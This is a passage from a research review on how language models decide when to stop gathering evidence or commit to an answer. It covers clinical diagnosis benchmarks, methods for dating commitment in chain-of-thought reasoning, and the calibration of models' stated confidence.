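Under a neutral prompt, the vast majority of diagnoses were premature. However, this prompt told the model to provide a diagnosis and its code, adding only that more information might still become available, so a model that diagnosed at once was following instructions. The result therefore shows that models seldom question such an instruction, not that they misjudge the evidence. Even with this prompt, when the psychiatrists thought the first section was not enough, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral 3.1 24B asked for more information in over half of cases, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than a tenth.

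A second prompt instructed the models to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient, and otherwise to say what was missing. Premature diagnoses became much less common and more diagnoses came on time, but the models also missed many diagnoses that the notes supported.

The same trade-off between errors appears when the model gets the whole note at once and may abstain. Presacan and colleagues ran this version five times with four models. The table gives the average percentages. The last two columns show the results of the signal detection formulas from the previous section, with every response except abstentions counted as a diagnosis.

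| Model | Diagnosed when the note was insufficient | Abstained when the note was sufficient | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med42 8B | 92 | 5 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70 | 14 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69 | 21 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 24 | 58 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Mistral made far fewer unsupported diagnoses than GPT-5.4 because it was more reluctant to diagnose. The two were equally good at telling sufficient notes from insufficient ones. None of the four models did this well, and Med42, which was trained for medicine, was no better than Qwen3. The exact d′ values are uncertain because errors in the psychiatrists' labels would lower every model's d′ and relatively few notes were insufficient. But the difference between Mistral's threshold for diagnosing and the others' is too large for these problems to explain.

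Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a larger reasoning allowance made little difference here. With the second prompt, it diagnosed 24% of the insufficient cases without reasoning, 19% with a small allowance and 23% with a large one. So the jump to answering early in nearly every case, which Feng and colleagues found in their test, is not a general effect of reasoning.

Presacan and colleagues also found that on-time diagnoses were more accurate than premature ones. This is consistent with the idea that stopping early causes errors, but does not establish it. Notes that support a diagnosis in their first section are probably easier, and an immediate diagnosis of such a note counts as on time. A fairer comparison would use the same case each time and vary only the point at which the model stops.

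### Does the model know the answer?

When a model makes a premature diagnosis that is wrong, it may have stopped before getting the evidence it needed, or it may lack the medical knowledge to use that evidence.

To separate them, Feng and colleagues took the cases in which a model had submitted a diagnosis prematurely and supplied the evidence up to the sufficiency point in a fresh conversation that left out the earlier diagnosis. They then measured the probability that the model assigned to each of the ten options. When the premature diagnosis had been wrong, the correct one now received the highest probability in 49.2–78.4% of cases, depending on the model.

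In those cases the model could recognise the disease but had stopped before getting the finding it needed. In the other 22–51%, it still chose a wrong diagnosis when given sufficient evidence, so searching longer would not have been enough on its own. Recognising a disease in a list of ten is also easier than naming it unprompted, so searching longer might correct a smaller share of wrong diagnoses in an open consultation.

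In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues scored the diagnoses that models submitted when they were blocked from submitting before t\*. They reran every premature case, including those with correct diagnoses, and let the model submit or keep waiting from t\* on. Between 33% and 51% of the cases changed from failure to success, and only 2–6% changed the other way. On the 371 cases in which Qwen3-32B had submitted prematurely, its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 62.3%. Easier cases cannot explain the gain, because the experiment compared results on the same cases.

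This is good evidence that stopping early caused many of the errors. The experiment does not offer a remedy, because the experimenters had to know t\* to decide when to lift the block. They also removed the blocked diagnoses from the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that has already stated a diagnosis would give it up.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problem is not merely a lack of medical knowledge, but their attempted remedy suggests that knowing which findings distinguish similar diseases does matter. They gave the models a reference collection describing these distinctions. They also had the same model review each proposed diagnosis in a separate conversation, where it could send the diagnosis back to wait for more evidence.

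With neither aid, Qwen3.8-27B submitted prematurely in 52.5% of 200 sampled cases. The check alone reduced this to 47%, the reference collection alone to 19.5%, and both together to 15%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the same pattern. Random pages from the collection barely improved accuracy, so the benefit came from the content and not from having more to read.

A model may therefore recognise a disease when given the decisive finding but fail to identify what evidence is missing before then. It can diagnose a fungus ball once the laboratory has described fungal threads, yet fail two turns earlier to identify the laboratory report as something that could change the diagnosis. A test that supplies the decisive finding measures only whether the model can recognise the disease. To decide to wait for that finding, the model must also work out which diagnoses remain possible and what would rule them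 out.

### When the model chooses the questions

In the tests by Feng and Presacan, models received the next piece of evidence whatever they said, whereas a doctor has to ask for it. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) had models interview a simulated patient, with up to 20 questions. Each patient had between one and four conditions, and the model had to name all of them without knowing how many there were. None of the six models tested, which included GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, found the exact set in more than 10% of interviews.

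Kesmen and colleagues tested whether the opening complaint affects which condition GPT-5.6 identifies. They created patients with two equally severe conditions and had the model interview each patient twice. Each interview opened with findings from a different condition. GPT-5.6 identified the condition that opened the interview about twice as often as the other one. Because each condition opened one of the two interviews, the difference comes from the opening and not from one condition being easier to spot.

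They then varied two of the opening symptoms. When both conditions could cause those symptoms, GPT-5.6 found the other condition in 51% of interviews, compared with 37% when only the opening condition could cause them. It named both conditions in only 32% of interviews in the first case and 27% in the second.

Kesmen and colleagues conclude that the model keeps asking about the diagnosis that the opening suggests. The difference in what it found is not enough to establish this, because a model could ask about the other condition and then neglect the answers. The conclusion gets some support from a comparison with a decision tree, which always picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the full set of conditions. On a group of respiratory cases, GPT-5.6 asked more questions than the tree and learned less from each.

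Asking poor questions was only part of the problem. When GPT-5.6 received the complete record, it named the exact set of conditions for only 10% of patients with two conditions. A simple statistical classifier got 91% right from the same records. The comparison is not fair, because the classifier had learned from about 80,000 cases produced by the same generator, but its success shows that the records contained enough information.

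Asking more questions did not help either. Kesmen and colleagues made GPT-5.6 continue past the point where it would have stopped, for up to 20 questions. For patients with two conditions, it then got an average of 1.3 diagnoses right. The extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses, and its list did not match the true set any better overall.

This looks like the opposite of what happened when Feng and colleagues blocked early submissions. The likely reason is that delay helps only if it brings evidence the model can use. Their cases provided the decisive finding regardless of what the model did, but a model that questions a patient badly can keep doing so for 20 turns.

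*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information 32 models requested in 20 complex blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, and in every round the model could request one item at a time before committing to a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, where they made fewer than two requests on average. The last round contained genetic results that help determine the treatment.

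Braitsch and colleagues did not mark the point at which the models had enough evidence, so the fall in requests alone does not show that they stopped too soon. A good specialist would also skip some of the available tests. Leaving out genetic results is harder to defend when the treatment depends on them.

The set-up may have discouraged requests. About 17% of requests were invalid and another 15% were for items not yet available, and the benchmark cancelled runs after too many wrong requests. After several refusals, a model might reasonably have made fewer requests.

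Models that obtained more of the information were also more accurate overall (correlation 0.69). But this may be because stronger models are better at both requesting and interpreting information. The blocking experiment by Feng and colleagues is better evidence that missing information causes errors, because it changes the information a given model receives.

The paper also lists premature closure among the main failures, based on Claude Opus 4.6's labels of errors in the models' written reasoning. Claude found errors in only 8.8% of the evaluations, though the coding scheme excluded incomplete work-ups, which the researchers measured separately. The number of requests is better evidence of when the models stop searching than these labels are.

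### Too little evidence, or the wrong cue?

A model may stop searching too soon because it requires too little evidence, or because its decision to stop depends on something other than the evidence, such as how long the conversation has lasted. Asking for more caution can help with the first problem, but a model with the second will then stop too late in some cases and still too early in others.

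The results do not show a general tendency to stop early. Qwen3-8B almost always submitted early, but Mistral abstained on most of the psychiatric notes that had sufficient information for a diagnosis, and Claude Opus 4.8 left most of its cases unanswered. With the reference collection and the check, Claude Opus 4.8 left only 8% unanswered and its accuracy rose from 34% to 85%, so inability to diagnose was clearly not why it had held back. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was among the models that diagnosed too readily in Safe-Psych, even when allowed to wait. The two are different versions, but the contrast suggests that whether a model tends to answer too early or hold back depends heavily on the test.

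Several results from Feng and colleagues show models responding to things that are not evidence. In one test, the researchers either repeated an earlier finding or added an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about sunny weather. Neither gave the model new information about the patient, but its next response differed between the two versions in 5.5–34.4% of comparisons. Changing which letter stood for which diagnosis altered the final outcome in 10–29% of cases.

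Feng and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model that was waiting would submit on the next turn. They gave a statistical predictor two turns, one followed by a submission and the other by more waiting, and checked whether it rated submission as more likely after the first. Given little more than which model it was and how far the case had progressed, the predictor was right 83.3% of the time. Adding the model's confidence in its leading diagnoses raised this only to 83.5%. If confidence largely determined when the models stopped, adding it should have helped more. This doesn't prove that the models were counting turns, because evidence also builds up as a case goes on.

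Other results show that evidence does affect the models' decisions. Qwen3.8-27B submitted at exactly the right turn in 46% of cases. With about 26 turns per case, a model whose timing didn't depend on the findings would rarely do that. Feng and colleagues also inserted misleading findings, such as a pressure test in the ear case that suggested fluid behind the eardrum. For eight of the nine models, strong misleading findings placed early in a case led to the wrong diagnosis 22–35 percentage points more often than weak ones of the same form.

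These results may mean that models detect conspicuous findings, whether decisive or misleading, but are poor at determining when gradually accumulating evidence is enough. That would explain why several models did fairly well on case reports that end in a biopsy and badly on psychiatric notes, which seldom contain a single decisive result. The two tests differ in many other ways, so this is only a hypothesis.

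### Deadlines, and training a model to stop

Search agents, which look things up over many steps, also respond to instructions about time and cost. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, agents kept querying sources they had judged useless, or stopped at whatever deadline the prompt stated.

An agent can reasonably take a deadline into account, as long as it still uses the evidence to decide when to stop. In the beads task, the best time to stop depends on the price of a bead, and a deadline can be a sign that time is valuable. But an agent that always searches until the deadline will stop too early when the deadline is short and waste effort when it is long. A tester who used only one deadline might call this agent hasty or overcautious, depending on the deadline's length.

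A better test would change the evidence and the deadline separately. In the ear case, a tester could move the laboratory report from turn 9 to turn 4 and keep the total number of observations the same. A model that responds to evidence should then tend to stop earlier, even if it requires too little evidence before stopping. One that goes by the length of the conversation would stop at the same turn as before. The tester could then leave the report where it was and change only the stated deadline. Feng and colleagues reordered only the evidence before the sufficiency point, so the decisive finding always arrived at the same turn.

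CaRT, the training method by Liu and colleagues, uses a similar contrast. Each training pair contains a conversation in which stopping is right and a copy with a small change that makes stopping wrong. The model learns to make and explain the correct decision in each. Because the two conversations are nearly the same, the model has to attend to the information that differs. If the training examples were unrelated conversations, it could learn a shortcut, such as stopping after a certain number of questions.

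Liu and colleagues tried this on medical diagnosis and maths problems. The trained models gathered information more efficiently and succeeded more often than models trained by other fine-tuning methods. This suggests that developers can teach a model to stop in response to the evidence, not just to wait longer. For diagnosis, though, the training may also pass on the blind spots of the diagnostic model they used to locate sufficiency points.

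Software debugging would need a different scoring method. A programmer can try a fix, run the tests and undo the change, so an early fix may be a quick way to find out more. Scoring the first attempted fix as a final answer would penalise sensible experiments. It would make more sense to score the agent when it declares the bug fixed, and to check whether it had already run the tests that could have proved it wrong.

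## When an answer becomes fixed during written reasoning

The prompt for a puzzle or an arithmetic problem usually contains every fact the model needs, so the model doesn't have to look for more evidence. It can still settle on an answer before it has worked out what the facts imply, and the finished response doesn't show when it settled.

The commitment time is the point in a chain of thought after which the model's preferred answer no longer changes. Researchers can't observe this preference directly, so they estimate it by scoring the answer options part-way through the text, having the model finish the text again from different points, or tracking the model's probabilities from word to word.

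### How to date a commitment

*The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) measures when a model commits to an answer on multiple-choice questions about pictures. The model first writes its full reasoning and chooses an option. The researchers then show it the same picture and question again with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of that reasoning. At each checkpoint, they calculate how strongly the model favours each option. The commitment point is the earliest checkpoint at which the model's final choice ranks first and stays first at every later checkpoint.

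Resampling instead lets the model continue writing. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, cut the reasoning in a finished response at every 10% of its length, from 10% to 90%, and had the model write 16 new continuations from each cut. Commitment at a cut is the share of continuations that end in the original answer. If only 8 of the 16 do, the text up to that point left the outcome open.

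The continuations have to be sampled at random. A model usually draws each token (a word or piece of a word) according to its probabilities, but it can also run greedily, always taking the most probable token. A greedy model restarted partway through its own response writes the same remainder, so it gives the same answer wherever it is restarted, even if another answer was almost as probable until the last line. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that replaying a deterministic run is therefore not evidence of early commitment.

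Their own method works on greedy runs because it uses the model's probabilities and not only the tokens it picked. It needs a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes and no. Write ξ for the model's state after the prompt and the reasoning so far, and y for a possible next piece of text made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The score of y is the log of the probability that the model would write it next:

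S(y | ξ) = log p(y₁ | ξ) + log p(y₂ | ξ, y₁) + …

If an answer has several wordings, their probabilities are added before taking the log. The log-odds score compares the two answers:

δ = S(yes | ξ) − S(no | ξ)

A positive δ means yes is more likely than no. If yes and no are the only possible answers, the probability of yes is 1 / (1 + e^−δ), which is 50% when δ is 0 and about 88% when δ is 2.

The answer onset is the first token at which a simple program can read the answer off the text. Let a_t be the answer that leads at token t, and a\* the answer the model eventually gives. Then

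commitment time = the earliest t before onset such that a_t = a\*, |δ_t| ≥ 2, and a\* stays in the lead from t until onset

lead = onset − commitment time

Zhang and colleagues use a threshold of 2 in their main results. Suppose a response gives its verdict, yes, at token 9.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 2.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
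| Probability of yes | 93% | 9% | 31% | 71% | 85% | 92% | 96% | 99% |

The model strongly favours yes at token 1, but this doesn't count because it then switches to no. Yes stays ahead from token 4 onward and reaches the threshold at token 6. The commitment time is 6 and the lead is 3 tokens.

### Leads in a simple sum

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on simple arithmetic. In the main task, the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even. It filled in a five-line template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of yes or no. In three versions of this task, the verdict appeared after 41–54 tokens on average, and the answer became fixed an average of 17–20 tokens before that. In a fourth task, which asked whether one pair of numbers had a larger sum than another, the verdict appeared after about 37 tokens, and the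 answer became fixed 31 tokens before it.

These averages overstate the typical lead on the even-or-odd tasks, where half the runs had a lead of about 10 tokens or less. The leads also depend heavily on the format. In a second run with stricter templates, they shrank to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens on the even-or-odd tasks and 13.7 on the comparison.

A positive lead doesn't necessarily mean that the model settled on an answer before writing it. In the original template, the line above the verdict already gives the answer, since "even" there means the verdict will be yes. But the program that detects the answer checks only the verdict. Starting a new line and writing "Verdict:" takes a few tokens, so a lead of three to five tokens may begin only after the model has, in effect, written the answer.

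### Why the commitment time is not a stopping rule

Stopping a model as soon as it commits would save a lot of computation, but this definition can't identify the onset while the model is still writing, because it uses the final answer as well as every score up to the onset. In the example above, a rule that stopped the model once δ went above 2 or below −2 would have stopped it at token 1, shortly before it switched answers.

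Zhang and colleagues tried a slightly more careful rule, which stopped the model once δ was above 2 or below −2 and the last three available scores favoured the same answer. On the even-or-odd tasks, the rule stopped the model almost immediately, and the leading answer at that point matched the model's final answer only 51–52% of the time, which is about chance. The leading answer in these runs changed between two and seven times on average. On the comparison task, where the leading answer changed less often, the rule was right 95% of the time.

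Rules tuned on some runs and tested on others did much better, matching the eventual answer in 90–100% of cases. But the rules chosen for the even-or-odd tasks also required the response to be at least 65–75% complete. That requirement is practical for a five-line template, but not for open-ended reasoning, whose length isn't known in advance.

### Harder tasks

On harder tasks, the answer often stays open for longer. Pan and colleagues looked only at questions that the model got wrong. On average across five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, had settled on its wrong answer by the midpoint of its reasoning in only 33.8% of these cases.

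They also report that, on average, the correct option was slightly ahead before any reasoning (28.5% to 26.8%) and the wrong one was slightly ahead a quarter of the way through (28.5% to 26.6%). They conclude that the model settles on the wrong option after the first quarter. But a gap of about two percentage points between averages doesn't show that individual responses had settled, and by their count most had not.

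Hou and Tang used logic puzzles in which five entities each take a different value. The clues only rule values out and leave several correct solutions. The table shows how much of the reasoning had passed when commitment to the final solution first reached 90%. Each cell is the median over 12 puzzles.

| Model | Puzzles with four solutions | Puzzles with six solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% | 70% |
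| OLMo 3.1 32B | 50% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 80% |

Commitment grew over much of the reasoning and jumped when the model first tried out an assumption, for example by writing "Suppose E4 = V2". Between the cuts on either side of that first trial, commitment rose by 44 percentage points for Qwen, 18 for OLMo and 11 for gpt-oss. This suggests that a tentative guess often decides the outcome. The analysis was exploratory and covered only responses that ended in a valid solution, so it doesn't show how commitment develops when a model fails to reach one.

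The reasoning was doing real work in these puzzles. When Hou and Tang made the models answer without it, the share of valid answers fell by 57–86 percentage points. (Some of that drop may come from the format, because the researchers also supplied the start of the answer and left the model only 48 tokens.)

In the walk-or-drive puzzle, by contrast, reasoning hardly helped. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that the user wanted to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether they should walk or drive. The user has to drive, because the car must be there to be washed. Out of 210 responses, 194 recommended walking, 10 driving and 6 neither, so 95% of the responses that chose an option were wrong.

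Extended thinking made little difference. With or without it, the model recommended walking in 85–100% of sampled responses, depending on the instructions, though 9 of the 10 correct answers came with thinking switched on. Some prompts even said that the car was parked in the user's driveway. In one response, the model wrote that the car might already be near the car wash, then continued without determining where it was.

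In an earlier run, thinking seemed to lower the share of wrong responses, mostly because Jo had limited each response to 1,024 tokens and many thinking responses reached the limit before giving an answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, most of the benefit disappeared.

Despite its title, the paper mainly reports an error rate, not when models commit to an answer. A model that fails to account for the need to bring the car will answer wrongly whether its answer becomes fixed in the first sentence or the last. Jo also tried to label whether each answer came before the reasoning, but dropped this measure because the labels did not match human judgement well enough.

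Preliminary evidence about timing comes from Jo, who used a second model, trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, to read that activity just before the recommendation. The reading was "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. But it was also "walk" for 5 of the 6 responses that went on to recommend driving. If those readings are right, the model was leaning towards walking but had not yet committed to it.

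Jo cites stronger evidence from Cox and colleagues (2026), who predicted final answers from a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity also changed the answer in over half of cases. On some tasks, then, much of the decision may come before the first written step.

### Why the timings differ

When an answer becomes fixed depends on the task. Using the same model and method for every task, Zhang and colleagues found that the answer became stable much earlier in the comparison task than in the even-or-odd tasks. One likely reason is that you can often see at a glance which pair of numbers has the larger sum, whereas changing any one number by 1 changes whether the total is even. In the logic puzzles, two of the three models also settled on an answer later when there were more solutions.

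The method matters at least as much. Scoring measures which answer the model would give if it had to answer now, while resampling measures which answer it will probably reach if it continues. Qwen3-4B got every even-or-odd question right in the main experiment, so if someone resampled those responses from the start, before the model had added anything up, nearly all the continuations would probably end in the right answer. Resampling would then place the commitment at the start of the response, while the log-odds score places it at token 26 of 43 on average.

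Puzzles with several correct answers suit resampling well because a model that solves them reliably can still reach different answers, so agreement between continuations is not just a sign of competence. But some agreement is expected even without earlier reasoning. On the six-solution puzzles, each model's most common solution made up 58–72% of its valid answers when it started afresh, compared with the 26% expected from random choice. A commitment of 60% near the start of the reasoning may therefore reflect the model's usual tendency on that puzzle rather than anything it has written.

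The thresholds for commitment also differ. In the multimodal study, an option only has to rank first, which it can do with a score below 30%, while the log-odds method requires about 88% and the table above uses 90%. Measuring when a model commits as a share of the text can also mislead, because a model that solves a problem and then checks its work will appear to commit earlier than one that solves it in the same number of words and stops.

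None of these studies isolates model size. In the logic puzzles, the 20-billion-parameter model settled on an answer later than both the 1.7-billion and the 32-billion models, but the three come from different developers. It would help to apply all three methods to the same responses from several sizes of one model family. The tests need the model's full reasoning, and option scoring and the log-odds score also need its probabilities. These requirements may be why all of these results come from open-weight models of modest size.

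### Starting down a wrong path

Another approach is to label the mistakes in a model's chain of thought. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) did this for grid puzzles, such as joining numbered islands with bridges. They had GPT-5-mini label 750 chains of thought written by DeepSeek V3.2, and analysed the 455 that ended in a wrong answer. They defined premature commitment as adopting a provably incorrect arrangement and keeping to it for at least three steps. GPT-5-mini applied this label to 32% of the failures.

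This definition covers models that are wrong and stay wrong, regardless of how much information they had when they chose. It would miss a model that guessed an arrangement without justification and happened to be right, but it would count one that reasoned carefully, made one mistake and built on it. The 32% figure is therefore not comparable with the 33.8% from the multimodal study, even though both papers use the term "premature commitment".

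Unlike most studies of this kind, *TopoBench* tests whether the labelled mistake causes failure. Maniparambil and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 puzzles with about 15% of the solution already filled in and asked it to continue. In one condition they replaced the correct opening with one that went wrong at the first move but did not yet break an obvious rule. Accuracy fell by 20.8 percentage points on the bridges puzzle and by 11.3 on Undead, a puzzle about placing monsters among mirrors. (The paper's introduction gives about 11 points for both.)

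A correct opening could have inflated the difference by solving part of the problem, but the researchers report that accuracy with it was similar to the model's normal accuracy. The result is good evidence that a wrong opening causes some failures, and it shows that the model often fails to recover from one. It doesn't explain why a model would choose a wrong opening itself, because the researchers chose this one.

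The experiment also shows that it is risky to judge how harmful a mistake is by how often it appears. Repeating the same reasoning appeared in 33% of failed attempts, about as often as premature commitment, yet adding it to the opening had no measurable effect. Breaking a rule of the puzzle appeared in only 4% of failures, but adding one such violation cut accuracy by about 11 points.

Maniparambil and colleagues tried 11 prompts on the bridges puzzle, including instructions to plan and examples of recovering from a mistake. None significantly improved results on the hardest puzzles.

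### Dropping a good line too soon

A model can also fail by giving up on a promising approach. Wang and colleagues named this "underthinking" in a January 2025 paper, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. To reduce it, they made words that signal a change of direction, such as "alternatively", less likely for a while after each new line of reasoning begins. This also discourages switching away from approaches that don't work.

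In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to identify which switches between lines of reasoning are mistakes. They find where a model switches by looking for telltale words and sudden rises in its uncertainty about the next token. They then give the model the question and one abandoned line of reasoning, and make it continue without words like "wait" or "but". If it reaches the correct answer, they treat the line as promising and the switch as unnecessary. Finally, they train the model to prefer the completed line to what it wrote after switching.

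On four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the training cut average response length by 19–35% and raised average accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points. It used only maths problems, but responses to programming problems also became shorter and more accurate. This is good evidence that the original models switched more than was useful.

If a model reaches the correct answer when it continues from an abandoned line of reasoning, that is weak evidence that the line was good. A model that can already solve the problem may reach the answer from almost any starting point, including a poor one that it abandons without saying "wait". One could check this by forcing the model to answer from the question alone. Only lines that raise the success rate above that level should be called promising.

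Underthinking and premature commitment require opposite changes. In *TopoBench*, DeepSeek V3.2 should have abandoned its wrong openings, while the models trained by Peng and colleagues were abandoning lines of reasoning they should have continued. As with abstention, making a model switch approaches more or less readily would reduce one fault and probably worsen the other.

### Fixed early or fixed too early?

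A model should settle easy questions early, so an early commitment time is not a fault in itself. To show that a model settled too early, a tester needs evidence that reasoning further, or weighing the facts it had more fairly, would have been worth the effort.

The log-odds score can't supply that evidence because it tracks the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In the comparison task, Qwen3-4B got 10 of 64 questions wrong, and in 8 of those it had committed to its wrong answer before giving it. It committed an average of 18.6 tokens before giving these wrong answers and 32.9 tokens before giving the right ones, so early commitment was not a warning sign in this task. Eight cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and the model probably wavered longer on the harder questions.

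The multimodal study does not make this comparison, because Pan and colleagues calculated the 33.8% from wrong answers only. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong, and 101 of those wrong answers were fixed by the midpoint. We would also need to know how many of the 700 right answers were fixed by then to tell whether early commitment is a bad sign.

| Right answers fixed by the midpoint | Error rate when fixed early | Error rate when fixed later |
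|---|---|---|
| 420 of 700 | 19% | 42% |
| 70 of 700 | 59% | 24% |

Answers fixed early are more reliable than the rest in the first row and much less reliable in the second. In both rows, about 34% of wrong answers had become fixed by the midpoint.

Even the full table would not show whether committing early causes errors, because the difficulty of a question affects both when a model commits and whether it is right. A better comparison would use many responses to the same question and check whether those that settled early were wrong more often. An even better test would delay the commitment and check whether accuracy improves, as Feng and colleagues did for diagnoses by blocking early submissions.

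The commitment time marks when the model's preferred answer stopped changing, but does not show whether it could still have changed. The answer may have stayed the same because the model ignored everything that came later or because nothing that came later gave it a reason to change. A model that favours the right answer from the start and then checks it properly will have an early commitment time, although it would have changed its answer if the check had failed. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not claim that the text after the commitment time is useless or misleading. A tester could separate these cases by inserting an error or a new fact after the commitment time and seeing whether the answer changes.

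Pan and colleagues provide some evidence that the model could have answered better. They left its written reasoning unchanged but shifted some of its attention from the text to relevant parts of the image as it gave its final answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this corrected 7–18% of the wrong answers, depending on the set of questions, and made 1–3% of the right ones wrong. In the corrected cases, the image contained enough information for the model to answer correctly, and its written reasoning had probably misled it. However, these rates cover all the errors, not just the third in which the answer was settled by the midpoint, so they don't show that settling early was the cause.

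## Stated confidence and holding on to a first answer

Overconfidence and holding on to a first answer both make a model's early mistake more harmful. Users are less likely to check an answer that the model states too confidently, and a model that holds on to its answer is less likely to correct it when users give it reasons to.

### Three things called confidence

"Confidence" can mean the probability a model assigns to its answer, which researchers read from the token probabilities. It can also mean the number the model gives when asked how sure it is, or the firmness of its wording, as in "It's B" compared with "It may be B".

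Suppose a pharmacy question has four options, and a model gives option B a token probability of 60%. When asked to state its confidence as a number, it writes 95%, but in an ordinary reply it writes "Probably B, but check with a pharmacist." If the model is right about 60% of the time on questions like this, its token probability is accurate and its wording is reasonable, but its stated number is far too high. A tester would therefore call the model overconfident if they recorded only the number, but not if they read only the reply.

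*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities. Models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they received their answers again and chose whether to give them to a user or reply "I don't know".

One way to score a confidence measure is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and check whether the right one received higher confidence. Guessing would succeed half the time. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities ranked the right answer higher 62–80% of the time, and stated confidence did so 51–68% of the time. Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one set, so its stated confidence was almost useless there. Stated confidence was usually better at predicting whether the model would later stand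 by its answer than whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities explained. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer, but was hardly better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right. Stated confidence therefore seems to include a tendency to commit that has little to do with correctness. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also found that stated confidence helped predict abstention even though it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

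Firmness of wording is harder to score, and counting phrases such as "I think" is a poor way to measure it. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, put 104 questions to eight models in several ways, such as asking what experts generally hold or what the model's own position is. The frequency of these phrases could change a lot without a matching change in how much of the response took a position. "I think" can also either announce a claim or soften it.

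A test of overconfident decisiveness would have to compare wording with correctness, which Liu and Ren did not do. A tester could show readers only the replies, ask them how likely each answer is to be right, and compare their estimates with the model's accuracy.

### Calibration on ten answers

For stated numbers, the comparison with accuracy is simple. Write pᵢ for the confidence stated for answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

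calibration gap = average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)

Brier score = average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A positive gap means overconfidence, and a lower Brier score is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, then averages the absolute difference between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by group size.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with 90% confidence and five with 50%.

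| Stated confidence | Right answers | Error in confidence | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 5 | 10 points too low | 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 |
| 50% | 2 of 5 | 10 points too high | 5 × 0.5² = 1.25 |

Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the calibration gap is zero. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, and the Brier score is (0.05 + 1.25) / 10 = 0.13.

Now suppose another model gets the same seven answers right but states 70% every time. Its gap and its ECE are both zero, yet its numbers give no clue about which three answers are wrong. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21, which is worse than 0.13. (Ten answers are far too few for a real test, since one more error in either group would change its accuracy by 20 points.)

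A drawback of the Brier score is that it also rewards accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% as its confidence scores about 0.05, even though its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

None of these scores shows whether the model stopped at the right time. As in the beads task, a model can stop too early or search for long enough whether it is well calibrated or overconfident.

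### Calibration in recent models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models under an analysis plan published in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%, but mostly underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

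People show the same hard-easy effect. It can arise simply because difficulty changes accuracy more than it changes confidence. A model that always stated 80% would be overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one, so the choice of questions can make the same model look overconfident or underconfident. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the gap between stated confidence and accuracy across 12 models ranged from −3 to 41 percentage points on standard tasks and from 20 to 63 on hard ones.

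A model's stated confidence also depends on the persona it is given. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues told three older models to answer as an expert, a layperson or a member of some social group, and the models' stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes.

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some needed calculation or spatial reasoning, others needed an exact word from a well-known book, and a quarter were about facts no model could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence would get a Brier score of about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse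 than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% for every answer.

The benchmark ranks Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated, but the model was underconfident on all four types of question. Its Brier score is good partly because it was often right and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The paper also argues that accuracy and calibration diverge, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence, since the two models' Brier scores are the same to three decimal places. The models that scored worse than guessing are better evidence, because several of them were reasonably accurate.

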